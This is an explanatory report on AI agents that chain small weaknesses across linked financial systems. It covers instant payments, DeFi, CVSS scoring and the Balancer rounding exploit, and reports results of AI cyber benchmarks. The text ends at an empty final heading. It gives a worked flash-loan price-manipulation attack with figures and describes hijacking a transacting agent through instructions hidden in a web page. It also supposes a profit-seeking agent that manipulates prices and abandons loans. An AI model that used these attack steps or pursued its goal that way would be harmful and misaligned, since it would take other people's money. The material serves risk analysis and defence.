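# AI agents that chain small weaknesses across linked financial systems: risk scenarios, monitoring and circuit breakers

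## Which financial systems are linked, and what does it mean to chain their weaknesses?

Financial protocols are the rules and software that carry out payments, trades and loans. They run bank networks, stock exchanges and services on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers keep in agreement. Money and prices pass between these systems all day, so a flaw in one can affect another. An exploit chain is a sequence of steps that combines several weaknesses to do harm that none of them allows alone. For example, an attacker might combine a leaked password in one system with a payment that nobody checks in another.

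People have built such chains for decades, and AI agents can now build them too. These agents are AI models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little or no human direction. The strongest models can find flaws, write code to exploit them and carry out attacks that combine several flaws over many steps, according to *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

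### Bank payments, trading venues and DeFi

A bank payment starts with a message from the payer's bank telling the payee's bank to credit anount, and the two banks then settle what they owe each other. Banks used to collect most transfers in batches and process them in office hours, which gave staff time to catch a wrong one. Instant payments remove that delay. The euro scheme runs around the clock, every day of the year, and the payee's bank has at most ten seconds to make the money available, according to the ECB's *Instant payments*. Providers in the euro area have had to let customers send instant payments since 9 October 2025, and electronic money and payment institutions must follow in April 2027, according to Finextra's *Europe’s Instant Payments Regulation and the 9 October deadline, explained*. The US central bank has its own service, FedNow, and the Boston Fed's *Instant Payments*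 also describes payments that settle in real time every day of the year.

A company that pays thousands of people uses a payout interface, a software connection for instructing automatic payments to others. Lenders pay out loans this way, and online marketplaces pay their sellers. The bank that receives an instruction can check that it carries the right credentials and stays within any rate limit, a cap on how much may leave an account or system in a given time. But the bank usually cannot tell whether the loan behind a payment exists.

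Trading venues involve more parties. An investor's order goes to a broker, which checks that the customer can pay and sends the order to an exchange. The exchange matches it with someone else's order. A clearing house then steps between buyer and seller and guarantees the trade to both. To back that guarantee, it collects collateral, called margin, from its member firms, and it asks for more when prices swing. Members pay much of this in cash through the banking system, often within the day. A jump in a price on an exchange therefore leads to many large bank payments, and a stoppage in bank payments can leave a financially sound firm unable to pay its margin on time. Aldasoro and colleagues describe payment, trading and post-trade platforms as tightly interconnected, and warn that disruptions can be hard to detect and unwind. Many exchanges already have circuit breakers, which automatically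 pause or slow activity when it crosses a set limit, and kill switches, which immediately stop one participant or system, either by hand or automatically.

Decentralised finance (DeFi) offers lending, trading and similar services without an intermediary firm. It runs on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move assets by fixed rules. A typical DeFi exchange is a pool of two assets, and its contract calculates the price from the amounts in the pool. A DeFi lender takes one asset as collateral, lends another, and lets others buy the collateral if its price falls too far. The lending contract needs a price oracle, a source from which smart contracts read asset prices. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, point out that any oracle can guarantee that a figure came from a particular source, but not that the figure is right.

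Smart contracts also allow flash loans, which banks do not offer. A flash loan requires no collateral, but the borrower must repay it within the same atomic transaction, a bundle of steps that either all take effect at once or all fail. If the repayment fails, the loan is undone along with every other step, so the lender can lend millions to a stranger without any risk of default. Flash loans also rely on composability, the ability of one smart contract to call others, which lets anyone combine services without permission. The borrower can trade on the scale of a large fund for the length of one transaction.

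Bridges move assets or messages between blockchains. A common design locks tokens on one chain and issues matching tokens on the other, which keep their value only while the originals stay locked. DeFi connects to ordinary finance mainly through crypto exchanges, which keep customers' money in banks and their tokens on blockchains. It also connects through the issuers of stablecoins, tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, because the issuers hold bank deposits and government debt as backing. Many oracles also supply DeFi with prices from crypto exchanges.

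### One sum of money, from a lender to a bridge

In a hypothetical theft, an intruder uses a lender's credentials to order a €100,000 payment through the lender's payout interface, for a loan that nobody applied for. The lender and its payment provider can both see the order's amount and receiving account, and either may be able to cancel it until the bank executes it. If the payment is instant, they have a few seconds to do so.

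The money arrives in the bank account of a mule, a person who lets criminals use an account. The paying bank can see where the money went, but only the receiving bank can see where it goes next. Neither can simply pull it back. *Instant payments* (2026), a paper from the banking-software vendor SBS, says an executed instant payment is final, with no card-style chargeback. India's central bank, the RBI, likewise says that payments to merchants typically come with a chargeback, while transfers from account to account have no comparable safeguard. The victim's bank can ask the receiving bank to freeze whatever is left, but thieves leave little time for that. *MHA’s I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud* (Ranjan, 2026) reports that Indian agencies describe money moving from payout systems to mule accounts and out again over fast bank transfers, after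 which the attackers delete the transaction records.

The money moves from the mule's account to a crypto exchange, where it is used to buy a stablecoin. The bank sees the payment to the exchange but nothing after it. The exchange sees a customer whose identity it has usually checked, a deposit, and a request to send tokens to an outside address, which it can refuse or delay. If it agrees, the tokens leave its hot wallet, a store of crypto assets whose signing system is connected to the internet, and the exchange can no longer recall them. Allen and colleagues list irreversibility among the characteristics of cryptocurrencies, along with the ability to create accounts and transfer funds without identification.

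The last step is a transfer across a bridge to another blockchain. On public blockchains, anyone can see the transfer on both ledgers, though the ledgers show addresses rather than names. Ordinarily, nobody can reverse it. The bridge's operators may be able to pause the bridge if they notice in time, and the issuers of the largest stablecoins can freeze tokens at an address, which stops the thief from spending them but does not by itself repay the lender. The lender can read the ledgers but does not know which address to look at, because the exchange has that information.

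### Software flaws, process gaps and economic design flaws

Once the intruder had the credentials, the rest of the attack did not depend on any malfunction. Chains can use three kinds of weakness, only one of which is a bug.

A software flaw makes a program do something its makers did not intend, such as show a password to a stranger. A zero-day is a flaw that the people responsible for the software do not yet know about, so they have no patch for it.

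A business process gap is a weakness in an organisation's procedures that exists even when its software works correctly. For example, a firm approves a new supplier after a careful check. Months later somebody changes the supplier's bank details, and the firm sends payments to the new account without rechecking the old approval. From the outside, every payment looks approved. A software patch cannot close this gap, so the firm has to change a procedure and pay for the staff time.

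An economic design flaw can exist even when the code is perfect and the staff are careful, because the rules reward abuse. The standard example is a price that a trader can move with little money. Suppose a DeFi pool holds $50,000 and an equal value of some token. Under a common pricing rule that keeps the product of the two amounts constant, spending about $21,000 on the token doubles its quoted price, before fees. A lender that relies on this quote will then lend twice as much against the same collateral. An auditor who read the pool's and the lender's contracts separately might find no error in either. Ordinary markets have the same weakness wherever a thinly traded price sets the value of a much larger contract.

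### Why severity scores miss chains

Security teams have more software flaws than they have time to fix, so they rank them. Each publicly catalogued flaw gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier and usually a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score is higher when a flaw is easy to exploit, needs no special access and would do severe damage, and a score of 9 or more counts as critical. Aldasoro and colleagues counted about seven new critical flaws a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25 and almost twenty a day after 1 April 2026, though they caution that growth in the software industry and the research community also raises the count.

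There are good reasons to rank flaws one at a time. Attackers never use most of them. *BOD 22-01*, a 2021 order to federal bodies from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, put the share with known public exploitation below 4%. No team of people could assess every combination, either. A firm with 200 open flaws has 19,900 possible pairs and about 1.3 million possible triples, nearly all of them useless to an attacker. In June 2026 CISA (2026) replaced the order with one that still ranks flaws singly, using four factors: whether the system is exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate its use, and how much technical damage would follow. Agencies fix the high-risk flaws quickly and defer the others.

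A single CVSS score leaves out what an attacker could do by combining one flaw with another. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US standards institute NIST, warns that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), from FIRST, the organisation that maintains the system, tells analysts to count only the damage they are confident an attacker can achieve. In its example, a web server reveals the administrator's password to anyone who sends a certain request. The analyst should record only a loss of confidentiality, because nobody has shown that the attacker has a place to log in. That rule is sensible for scoring one flaw, but the score would understate the possible damage if a second flaw gave the attacker access to a login page.

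The guide does show how to describe a chain. Flaw A gives full control of a machine, but only to someone who already has an account on it. Flaw B lets a stranger on the internet run code on that machine if a user unwittingly helps, but does little damage alone. An attacker who starts with B gains the access that A requires, so the analyst describes the pair as having B's easy access and A's heavy damage. But FIRST offers this as guidance, not as a formal metric, and the analyst must already know which flaws can be chained. Scanners and patching queues use the separate scores.

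Attackers have used that gap for years. According to CISA, some of the most devastating attacks included flaws rated high, medium or low, with the lower-rated ones providing a first foothold. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a note from the ESRB, the EU board that monitors risks to the financial system, argues that a surge in newly discovered critical flaws will leave minor ones unpatched for longer, and that attackers may chain these into a more powerful attack.

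CVSS also covers only the first of the three kinds of weakness. Approvals that nobody rechecks and prices that are cheap to move don't get CVEs. If a chain starts with a medium-rated bug and ends at an unchecked payout, the security team's list will show only the bug and its medium rating.

### Three routes to harm

An attacker may direct an AI agent at a target. CERT-In, India's computer emergency team, has tied thefts from lenders in autumn 2026 to attackers who used AI tools for much of the work (IANS, *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate*, 2026). The attackers also targeted payment firms and crypto exchanges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026).

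An attacker may instead hijack an agent that someone else runs for an honest purpose. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) sorts blockchain agents by their autonomy. Some only answer questions, such as how much a wallet holds. Others carry out an explicit order to swap one token for another, and the most autonomous pursue a goal over many steps, such as finding the best return across several DeFi lenders. An agent that transacts often needs access to its owner's private key, the secret that signs transactions, so whoever manipulates the agent's decisions can spend the owner's money. A false instruction hidden in a web page that the agent reads may be enough to do this without any break-in.

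There may also be no attacker. An agent with a lawful goal, such as a high return on a fund's money, may find a strategy that profits by harming others. For example, it could push up the price of a thinly traded asset, borrow against it and never repay the loan. Defences that look for intruders would miss this agent because its credentials are valid and its owner asked for profit, so protection has to come from limits on what any agent may do. Romandini and colleagues found in a 2025 survey that agents pursuing goals on their own were still largely experimental in DeFi.

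"Chaining across protocols" therefore covers both proven events and scenarios that have not occurred. Attackers have combined software flaws with the misuse of payout interfaces, and in DeFi they have combined flash loans with prices that were easy to move. No AI agent has carried a chain from a bank through a trading venue into a clearing house and brought down the services that other firms depend on. Such an attack would pose a systemic risk, meaning that trouble in one part of finance could impair the whole financial system. The ESRB takes this possibility seriously because an incident could spread through payments, clearing and settlement, but it calls its three scenarios hypothetical and does not estimate their likelihood. It adds that most cyber incidents in finance so far have stayed within the institution where they began.

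## How do several small flaws add up to a large loss?

Small flaws add up when one step changes something that a later step relies on, such as a price, a balance or a permission. Each system then responds correctly to its inputs, and the loss comes from the order in which somebody arranged those inputs.

### A price that a trader can move

Suppose a DeFi exchange pool holds 1,000 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and $2,000,000 in a dollar stablecoin. The pool uses the constant-product rule, x · y = k, where x is the amount of ETH, y the number of dollars and k is 2 billion here. The pool's price is y divided by x, or $2,000 per ETH. A separate lending contract accepts ETH as collateral, reads the price from this pool and lends up to 75% of the collateral's value. A trader who owns 100 ETH, worth $200,000, puts five steps into one atomic transaction:

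1. The trader borrows $2,000,000 by flash loan.
2. The trader spends it all on ETH in the pool. The pool now has $4,000,000, so it must keep 500 ETH for the product to stay at 2 billion, and the trader receives the other 500. The price becomes $4,000,000 ÷ 500 = $8,000.
3. The trader deposits the original 100 ETH with the lender. At $8,000 each they count as $800,000, and the trader borrows 75% of that, $600,000.
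4. The trader sells the 500 ETH back to the pool for $2,000,000, and the price returns to $2,000.
5. The trader repays the flash loan and never comes back for the collateral.

The trader has given up $200,000 of ETH and kept $600,000, a gain of $400,000. At a fee of 0.3% per trade, trading into the pool and back costs about $6,000. The flash loan may also carry a fee. The DeFi lender Aave charged 0.09% in 2020, which would be $1,800 here. The lending contract is left with $200,000 of collateral against a $600,000 debt that nobody will pay.

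Every part worked as designed. The pool kept its product constant and earned its fees, and the flash lender got its money back. The lending contract read the price accurately and applied its 75% limit. The contract's designers had assumed that the pool's price matched the price of ETH elsewhere. This is usually true because other traders correct any gap within minutes, but they can't act in the middle of an atomic transaction.

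A time-averaged price breaks this chain. If the lender uses the average over the last 30 minutes, the $8,000 quote carries no weight, because the whole transaction takes effect at a single moment. The lender values the collateral at $200,000 and offers $150,000, so the trader would lose money by abandoning the collateral. To move the average, the trader would have to hold the price up for minutes, without a flash loan, while others sold ETH into the pool at up to four times its value. But the average also lags a real fall in price. If ETH dropped to $1,200 and stayed there, the 30-minute average would still be about $1,733 ten minutes later, and the lender would lend $1,300 against each ETH.

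A borrowing cap limits what the trader can earn from the false price but doesn't correct it. If loans against ETH were capped at $100,000, the trader would deposit about 17 ETH and still clear about $59,000. The attack stops being profitable only when the cap falls to roughly $10,000, because a pool this small is cheap to move. In a pool a hundred times as deep, a cap of nearly $1 million would prevent a profit. So a lender has to base the cap on the depth of the market that supplies the price, and lower it if that market shrinks.

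*Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) is an early academic analysis of such attacks, based on two from February 2020. In one, a lender called bZx took the price of a dollar stablecoin, sUSD, from two exchanges. The attacker borrowed 7,500 ETH by flash loan and spent 900 of it on those exchanges, which raised the quoted price of sUSD about two and a half times. The attacker then bought more sUSD at a normal price on a third market, deposited all the sUSD as collateral and borrowed ETH against it. The attacker made a profit of about $635,000 and paid a transaction fee of $119. Using two price sources did not protect bZx because both prices were cheap to move.

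The other attack, three days earlier, earned about $350,000 by exploiting a software bug as well as an economic flaw. The attacker used borrowed money to take a large position on bZx, and the resulting trade moved the price so far that the position was immediately worth less than its debt. According to Qin and colleagues, bZx's code contained a check that should have rejected the trade, but the contracts did not call it properly.

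Losses soon far exceeded these sums. *Security Analysis of DeFi* (2022) lists seven flash loan attacks between October 2020 and April 2022, with losses of $24 million to $200 million each. Flash loans are not harmful in themselves. Qin and colleagues found that people mostly used them to profit from price differences between exchanges and to close out bad loans.

### How a rounding error cost Balancer about $128 million

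Balancer is a DeFi exchange whose users deposit assets into pools and receive pool tokens that represent shares of the pool. On 3 November 2025 an attacker drained pools in its second version, V2. Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, put the loss at $128.64 million across six blockchains in under 30 minutes. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) uses a different scope and reports a loss of more than $100 million across nine networks.

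Smart contracts calculate in whole numbers of very small units, so they often have to round. The usual rule is to round in the pool's favour, but Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains that one step in the affected pools always rounded down, even where that favoured the user. Someone who asked for an exact amount of an asset could therefore pay for slightly less than they took. An error of one unit is far less than the trading fee in a pool with a billion units, but it is a tenth of the balance in a pool with ten.

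Two ordinary features let the attacker reduce a full pool's balances until they were so low that rounding mattered. These pools treated their own pool token as one of the assets that people could trade in them, and Balancer let users batch many swaps and settle only the net result at the end. The attacker could therefore owe pool tokens until the batch ended and exchange them for nearly all of a pool's real assets.

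The attacker then made many small swaps within the same batch, each of which slightly underpaid the pool. Such losses compound. For example, if each round removed 1% of what was left, a hundred rounds would leave 37%. Balancer's code calculated the price of a pool token from the pool's remaining value, so that price fell too. Finally, the attacker used the lower price to buy back the pool tokens they owed, and kept the difference.

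The attacker would have earned almost nothing from the rounding error alone. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, note that in a well-stocked pool another check would have rejected large shifts in the balances. They call the rounding the root cause, but the theft also depended on the batch, the temporary debt and a pool that a user could empty at will.

### Why four audit firms did not stop it

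The weakness had been in public code since 2021. The programmers knew that the step always rounded down, and left a comment saying that they expected the impact "to be minimal". An early version of the comment added that there would be no error unless later code replaced a certain scaling function. Between July and September 2021, Balancer's developers added new types of pool that replaced that function to account for exchange rates. According to Brener and colleagues, this made the previously harmless rounding exploitable.

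Four firms reviewed parts of V2, each with a different scope. OpenZeppelin reviewed older pools that did not have the problem. Trail of Bits came closest to identifying it in October 2021, when it reported the rounding in a related type of pool. It rated the finding "undetermined severity" because it could not tell whether anyone could exploit the rounding there. Like a CVSS score, the rating covered only the damage that the reviewers could demonstrate. In September 2022, Trail of Bits reviewed the pools that the attacker later drained, but the agreed scope excluded the mathematical library involved.

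Certora's engineers went beyond reading the code and proved mathematically in 2022 that nobody could create pool tokens without adding assets, and that users' balances never exceeded the total supply. Both properties held during the theft, but neither covered what a long series of swaps could do to a pool's value. Certora has since named two rules that would have exposed the flaw: swapping one asset for another and back must never yield a gain, and no user's action may lower the value of a pool token.

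These firms were explaining their own misses, and had reason to stress the limits of what their client had asked them to check. But their accounts agree on the cause, and the dates and scopes they give are consistent. Audits may still be useful despite this episode. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks*, found that attackers had hit 23 of 563 audited protocols (4%) and 33 of 213 unaudited ones (15%). They treat this as a rough approximation because it rests on 56 attacks, and audited projects may well be more careful in other ways. In a separate statistical model of past incidents, they found no strong evidence that audits and pause functions reduced the harm once an attack occurred.

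### How copies of the code spread the loss

Balancer ran the same contracts on several blockchains, and other projects had copied them. An attacker who worked out the method once could use it wherever the same code held money. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) describes a coordinated exploit of Balancer and several copies on the same day. Balancer's preliminary account, reported by the crypto news outlet ForkLog, named two of the affected copies, Beets and BEX, which runs on the Berachain blockchain.

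This risk spreads differently from the chain inside each pool. Pools on different networks had the same weakness from the start, so those on one network were at risk even if those on another did not fail. A user who split deposits between Balancer and BEX for safety was exposed to the same flaw in both.

Attackers have hit copied projects this way before. In May 2021 an attacker took $45 million from a project called PancakeBunny, and within about two weeks attackers hit three of its imitators in a similar way. Zhou and colleagues inferred from the delay that attackers did not yet have automated tools to find and repeat such cases. The losses in 2025 came much faster, but one attacker could have prepared every target in advance, so the speed alone does not prove that attackers now have such tools. Trail of Bits notes that the rounding flaw used to empty Hundred Finance in 2023 reappeared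 in several other protocols, including Sonne Finance in 2024.

People who noticed the Balancer attack had little time to understand it. Certora reports that the first attacks came at 09:45 in its time zone, that it discovered them at 10:15 and that it identified the cause at 12:30. Pauses limited the damage in some newer pools, and rescuers later recovered part of the money. The Block's *Balancer plans to distribute $8 million in recovered funds* puts the amount recovered at roughly $28 million, while BlockSec cites a reported figure of about $45 million. In *On the Future of Balancer*, co-founder Martinelli cited the exploit and the reputational damage when he announced that the company behind the protocol would close.

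### Attacks as paths through a graph

Both examples fit a simple model. Qin and colleagues write each step of an attack as a function that takes the current state of the contracts and balances, along with the amounts the attacker chooses, and gives a new state from which the next step begins. The steps form a graph in which each dot is a state, such as "the pool quotes $8,000", and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. Some arrows use ordinary services, such as a flash loan, and others exploit flaws. An exploit chain is a path from a state the attacker can already reach to one in which the attacker has somebody else's money.

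The same drawing works for a bank. A leaked password is an arrow from "outside" to "logged in", and a payout that nobody checks is an arrow from "logged in" to "money gone". Removing either arrow cuts every path that runs through it, so a defender does not have to fix everything. But a new feature adds arrows, which can complete a path to a loss. That happened to Balancer in 2021, when it added new pools in which the old rounding step could lead to a loss.

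Connections between systems make the number of possible paths grow much faster than the number of systems. Suppose each system offers five possible actions, and an attacker tries sequences of three different actions. One system allows 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 sequences, and two unconnected systems allow 120 in total. If the systems are connected and the attacker can mix their actions, there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 sequences. Of these, 600 use actions from both systems, so a team that reviews only one system will not find them.

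Nearly all such sequences fail. If, for illustration, each of three actions had an independent one-in-ten chance of working, one sequence in 1,000 would succeed.

| Connected systems | Possible actions | Three-step sequences | Expected number that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 60 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 10 | 720 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 15 | 2,730 | 2.73 |
| 4 | 20 | 6,840 | 6.84 |

Four isolated systems would have an average of 0.24 working sequences in total, so an attacker would probably find none, while four connected systems would have about seven. Real systems are less uniform. Many actions can't follow one another because they involve different assets or need permissions the attacker lacks, and a single good check can block thousands of sequences. The true numbers could therefore be far lower, but the growth comes from the connections and doesn't depend on the one-in-ten guess.

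A path can also fail for economic reasons. The fees may exceed the gain, the lender may not have enough money to lend, or another trader may move the price first. *Beyond Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that about 75% of 4,364 contracts reported as vulnerable were not exploitable. Some of those reports were false alarms, and others described real flaws that attackers could not exploit. This is good for defenders on average, but it also means they receive many warnings about harmless flaws, so a finding of "undetermined severity" is easy to put aside.

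### Why cheap search matters more than brilliance

Insight lets a brilliant attacker succeed with fewer attempts, which is an advantage when each attempt takes a lot of time or money. If attempts take almost none of either, a mediocre attacker can try the unpromising ones as well.

Attacks are unusually easy to test in DeFi. Anyone can copy the public state of a blockchain and test transactions on the private copy, which Zhou and colleagues list among an attacker's basic abilities. A failed test uses some computing time and alerts nobody. A program can also easily tell whether a test succeeded, because it only has to check whether the attacker's balance went up. Attacks on banks are harder to test this way. An outsider can obtain some of the software a bank runs, but not its balances, its permissions or the habits of its staff, and testing on the real system may set off an alarm.

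Even in 2020, software could do part of the work. Qin and colleagues gave an optimiser the steps of the two February attacks and let it choose the amounts. In about 6 milliseconds, it calculated that the attackers could have made $829,500 from one attack instead of about $350,000. In about 13 milliseconds, it calculated that they could have made $1.1 million from the other instead of $635,000. The optimiser could not invent the steps, and people had to adjust some of its answers by trial and error because the model only approximated the real contracts.

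AI agents can now propose the steps too. Zhang and colleagues built a system in which one agent plans an attack on a test contract, another writes the code and a third runs it. If the code fails, the system repairs it, or returns to planning if the plan rested on a false assumption. Most attack paths still fail, but a person no longer has to spend hours testing each one.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, had AI agents recreate past DeFi attacks on copies of the blockchains. The best-performing agent cost $2.39 per case, and the median profit in the original attacks was $49,000. At those figures, a search breaks even if about one attempt in 20,000 succeeds, whereas a specialist whose time costs $500 per attempt needs about one success in 100. The comparison favors the agents because the benchmark identified the flawed function and the type of flaw for them. An attacker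 without those hints would spend more on each success, but even if matching the specialist's odds took a hundred times the benchmark cost, the attacker would still spend less than half as much as the specialist.

Balancer's history partly supports the same view. In 2021 Trail of Bits found several similar rounding errors with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs. So a fairly simple automated search had already found this kind of flaw. The remaining step was to keep looking for a sequence of swaps that made such an error profitable. Someone had evidently done that by November 2025, but we can't tell from the published analyses how much insight it took.

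Defenders can run the same searches, and they know their own systems better. But they have to state in advance what must never happen, and Certora wrote its two missing rules for Balancer V2 with hindsight. Large systems are also harder to check. When Certora's engineers checked Balancer V3, some calculations were too complex for a complete proof, so they proved the there-and-back rule for a simplified pool and added conventional tests for the rest.

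### How many attacks really span several protocols?

Studies tend to sort attacks by cause or difficulty, not by how many protocols they involve, so estimating the share that involve several protocols takes some inference. Zhou and colleagues examined 181 incidents on two blockchains, Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, between April 2018 and April 2022, with total losses of at least $3.24 billion. Coding flaws in contracts contributed to 42% of the incidents and flaws in a protocol's design to 40%, and one incident could have several causes. The most common single type, at 15%, was manipulation of a price that a contract read from the blockchain. This and other unsafe dependencies on outside contracts or tokens account for at most about three in ten incidents, since some may be counted more than once.

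Huang and colleagues cover 541 attacks from 2020 to 2026. An AI model rated each attack from code that reproduces it, partly by how long a person would need to write that code. It rated 42% as easy, meaning that a single step was enough, such as calling a function that should have been restricted. Another 47% were multi-step operations, for example with a flash loan, and 11% were complex chains across protocols. These ratings measure difficulty more than the number of protocols involved. Many attacks in the middle group also involved two protocols, since the flash lender and the victim are often separate. The share that spans several protocols is therefore between 11% and 58%, depending on whether one counts a lender that only supplied the money. I would put more weight on the lower end, because a flash lender that works normally and gets repaid adds capital to an attack but no weakness.

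Counting the protocols involved in an attack can also miss chains of flaws within a single protocol. The Balancer theft combined a rounding error, a batch function and a temporary debt, all inside one protocol, so this count would group it with single-step attacks. Research tools similarly missed most flaws in protocol design. Of the 29 tools that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, 26 addressed coding flaws in contracts and 15 addressed design flaws, and on average each tool covered only 6% of the design flaws on the researchers' list.

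The share of incidents is also a poor guide to the share of money. The attacks that Huang and colleagues collected earned about $1.1 billion in total, $513 million of it from a single attack. With losses this uneven, a rare type of attack could cause most of the damage one year and almost none the next.

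## How well can AI agents find and carry out such attacks?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 1 December 2026 that the strongest AI agents can take over a hardened test network without human help. Published tests on smart contracts mostly use older models, and their results conflict. One agent repeated 12 out of 12 recent thefts in simulation, while five other agents repeated none of 22 others. None of these tests required an agent to carry an attack from one financial institution into another.

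### Company networks

AISI uses cyber ranges, private networks built for practice attacks. Its newest range, Zero Energy, imitates a firm doing sensitive commercial research. An agent starts with a connection to the network but no password, and must gain administrator control of the research systems. AISI's earlier ranges included a weak route planted for agents to find, but Zero Energy does not.

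AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Median time and cost were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

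Besides running known attacks, the models formed and tested hypotheses about the defences, combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The range's machines had automatic protection, but no security staff or AI system responded to alerts. One of the stronger Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the agents skip the outer machines they were meant to break into first. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. But AISI thinks better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' results.

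For a bank, the absence of security staff is probably the most important of these caveats. A 15-hour intrusion gives a security team many chances to notice something odd, and even the fastest run lasted five hours. The results don't show how many of the 23 successful runs a competent team would have stopped.

AISI's tests show how quickly the models have improved. Its earlier range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, became the first to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version later succeeded in 6 of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3. AISI describes the network as small and undefended. The agents started with access to it and, AISI adds, were not penalized for setting off alerts. Two models passed Zero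 Energy, a much harder test, less than eight months later.

### Turning single flaws into working attacks

To break into a network, an attacker usually has to turn individual software flaws into something useful. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two benchmarks for this skill. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The agent receives the flawed program and the patch, and earns credit for each of 16 abilities an attacker might gain, up to running any code they like. Mythos Preview reached that top level for 21 of the flaws, and no other model reached it for any under the same conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has since reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, so the benchmark can no longer separate the best models.

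The other benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 patched flaws in widely used software. With some standard defences turned off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic were most concerned that Mythos Preview could combine such partial gains into complete attack chains. Anthropic reports that its later Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms its Claude Opus 5 on both benchmarks.

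Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests in which agents must find zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, on their own in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved a challenge at the highest level, "Elite". In a separate test of complete attacks, which requires planning and recovery from failed steps, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

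### Repeating past thefts from smart contracts

Researchers can measure an agent's success in money because they can test attacks on a copy of a blockchain. Xiao, Killian and colleagues did this in December 2025 in a project run by Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, contains 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, an agent gets the source code, the contract's balances and an hour. It passes if it ends with at least 0.1 more units of the blockchain's currency than it started with.

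Ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. This count is generous because each model had eight attempts at each contract, and a single success by any model was enough. The models' training data could also have included accounts of many of the thefts.

To reduce that second problem, the researchers looked separately at thefts after the models' training data ended, which for most models meant after March 2025. Three models together exploited 19 of these 34 contracts, worth up to $4.6 million. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, exploited 13 of the 20 that attackers hit after June 2025. The success rate was no lower on newer cases, which suggests that memory does not explain most of the result. The dollar total is less informative because two contracts accounted for 92% of it.

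In one of those two, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million from the same flaw by draining every pool that listed the flawed token. Balancer's attacker similarly gained from copies of the same code. Both agents' results would count equally in a success rate, despite the difference in harm.

Cheng and colleagues reran the benchmark in May 2026 on 12 contracts from thefts reported since January. Mythos Preview exploited all 12, taking $35 million in simulated funds, about $15 million more than the next-best model. They calculate that simulated exploit revenue for Anthropic's best models had been doubling every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. That rate is a poor basis for a forecast because it rests on a handful of models and 12 contracts of very unequal value. The perfect success rate is harder to dismiss, although the model had eight attempts at each contract.

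### A search for unknown flaws

Contracts that have already been robbed are easier targets than the average contract because each one is known to contain a flaw. Xiao and colleagues therefore also ran two agents on contracts with no known flaw. From 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain between April and October 2025, they selected the 2,849 that issued an actively traded token, had published source code and had at least $1,000 available for trading.

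The GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 once over all the contracts cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218, or $109 per flaw, before any labour. The flaws were simple. In one contract, a function meant only to estimate a reward also changed users' balances. In the other, the code didn't check who should receive certain fees.

This search showed that an agent could find unknown flaws and earn just enough to cover its computing costs. It provided little evidence about large DeFi lenders or exchanges, which hold far more money and which many more people have examined. The researchers found no meaningful link between an exploit's complexity and the money it yielded. Revenue depended mainly on how much the contract held, so an equally simple mistake in a large contract would have made the search far more profitable.

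### Detecting, exploiting and patching

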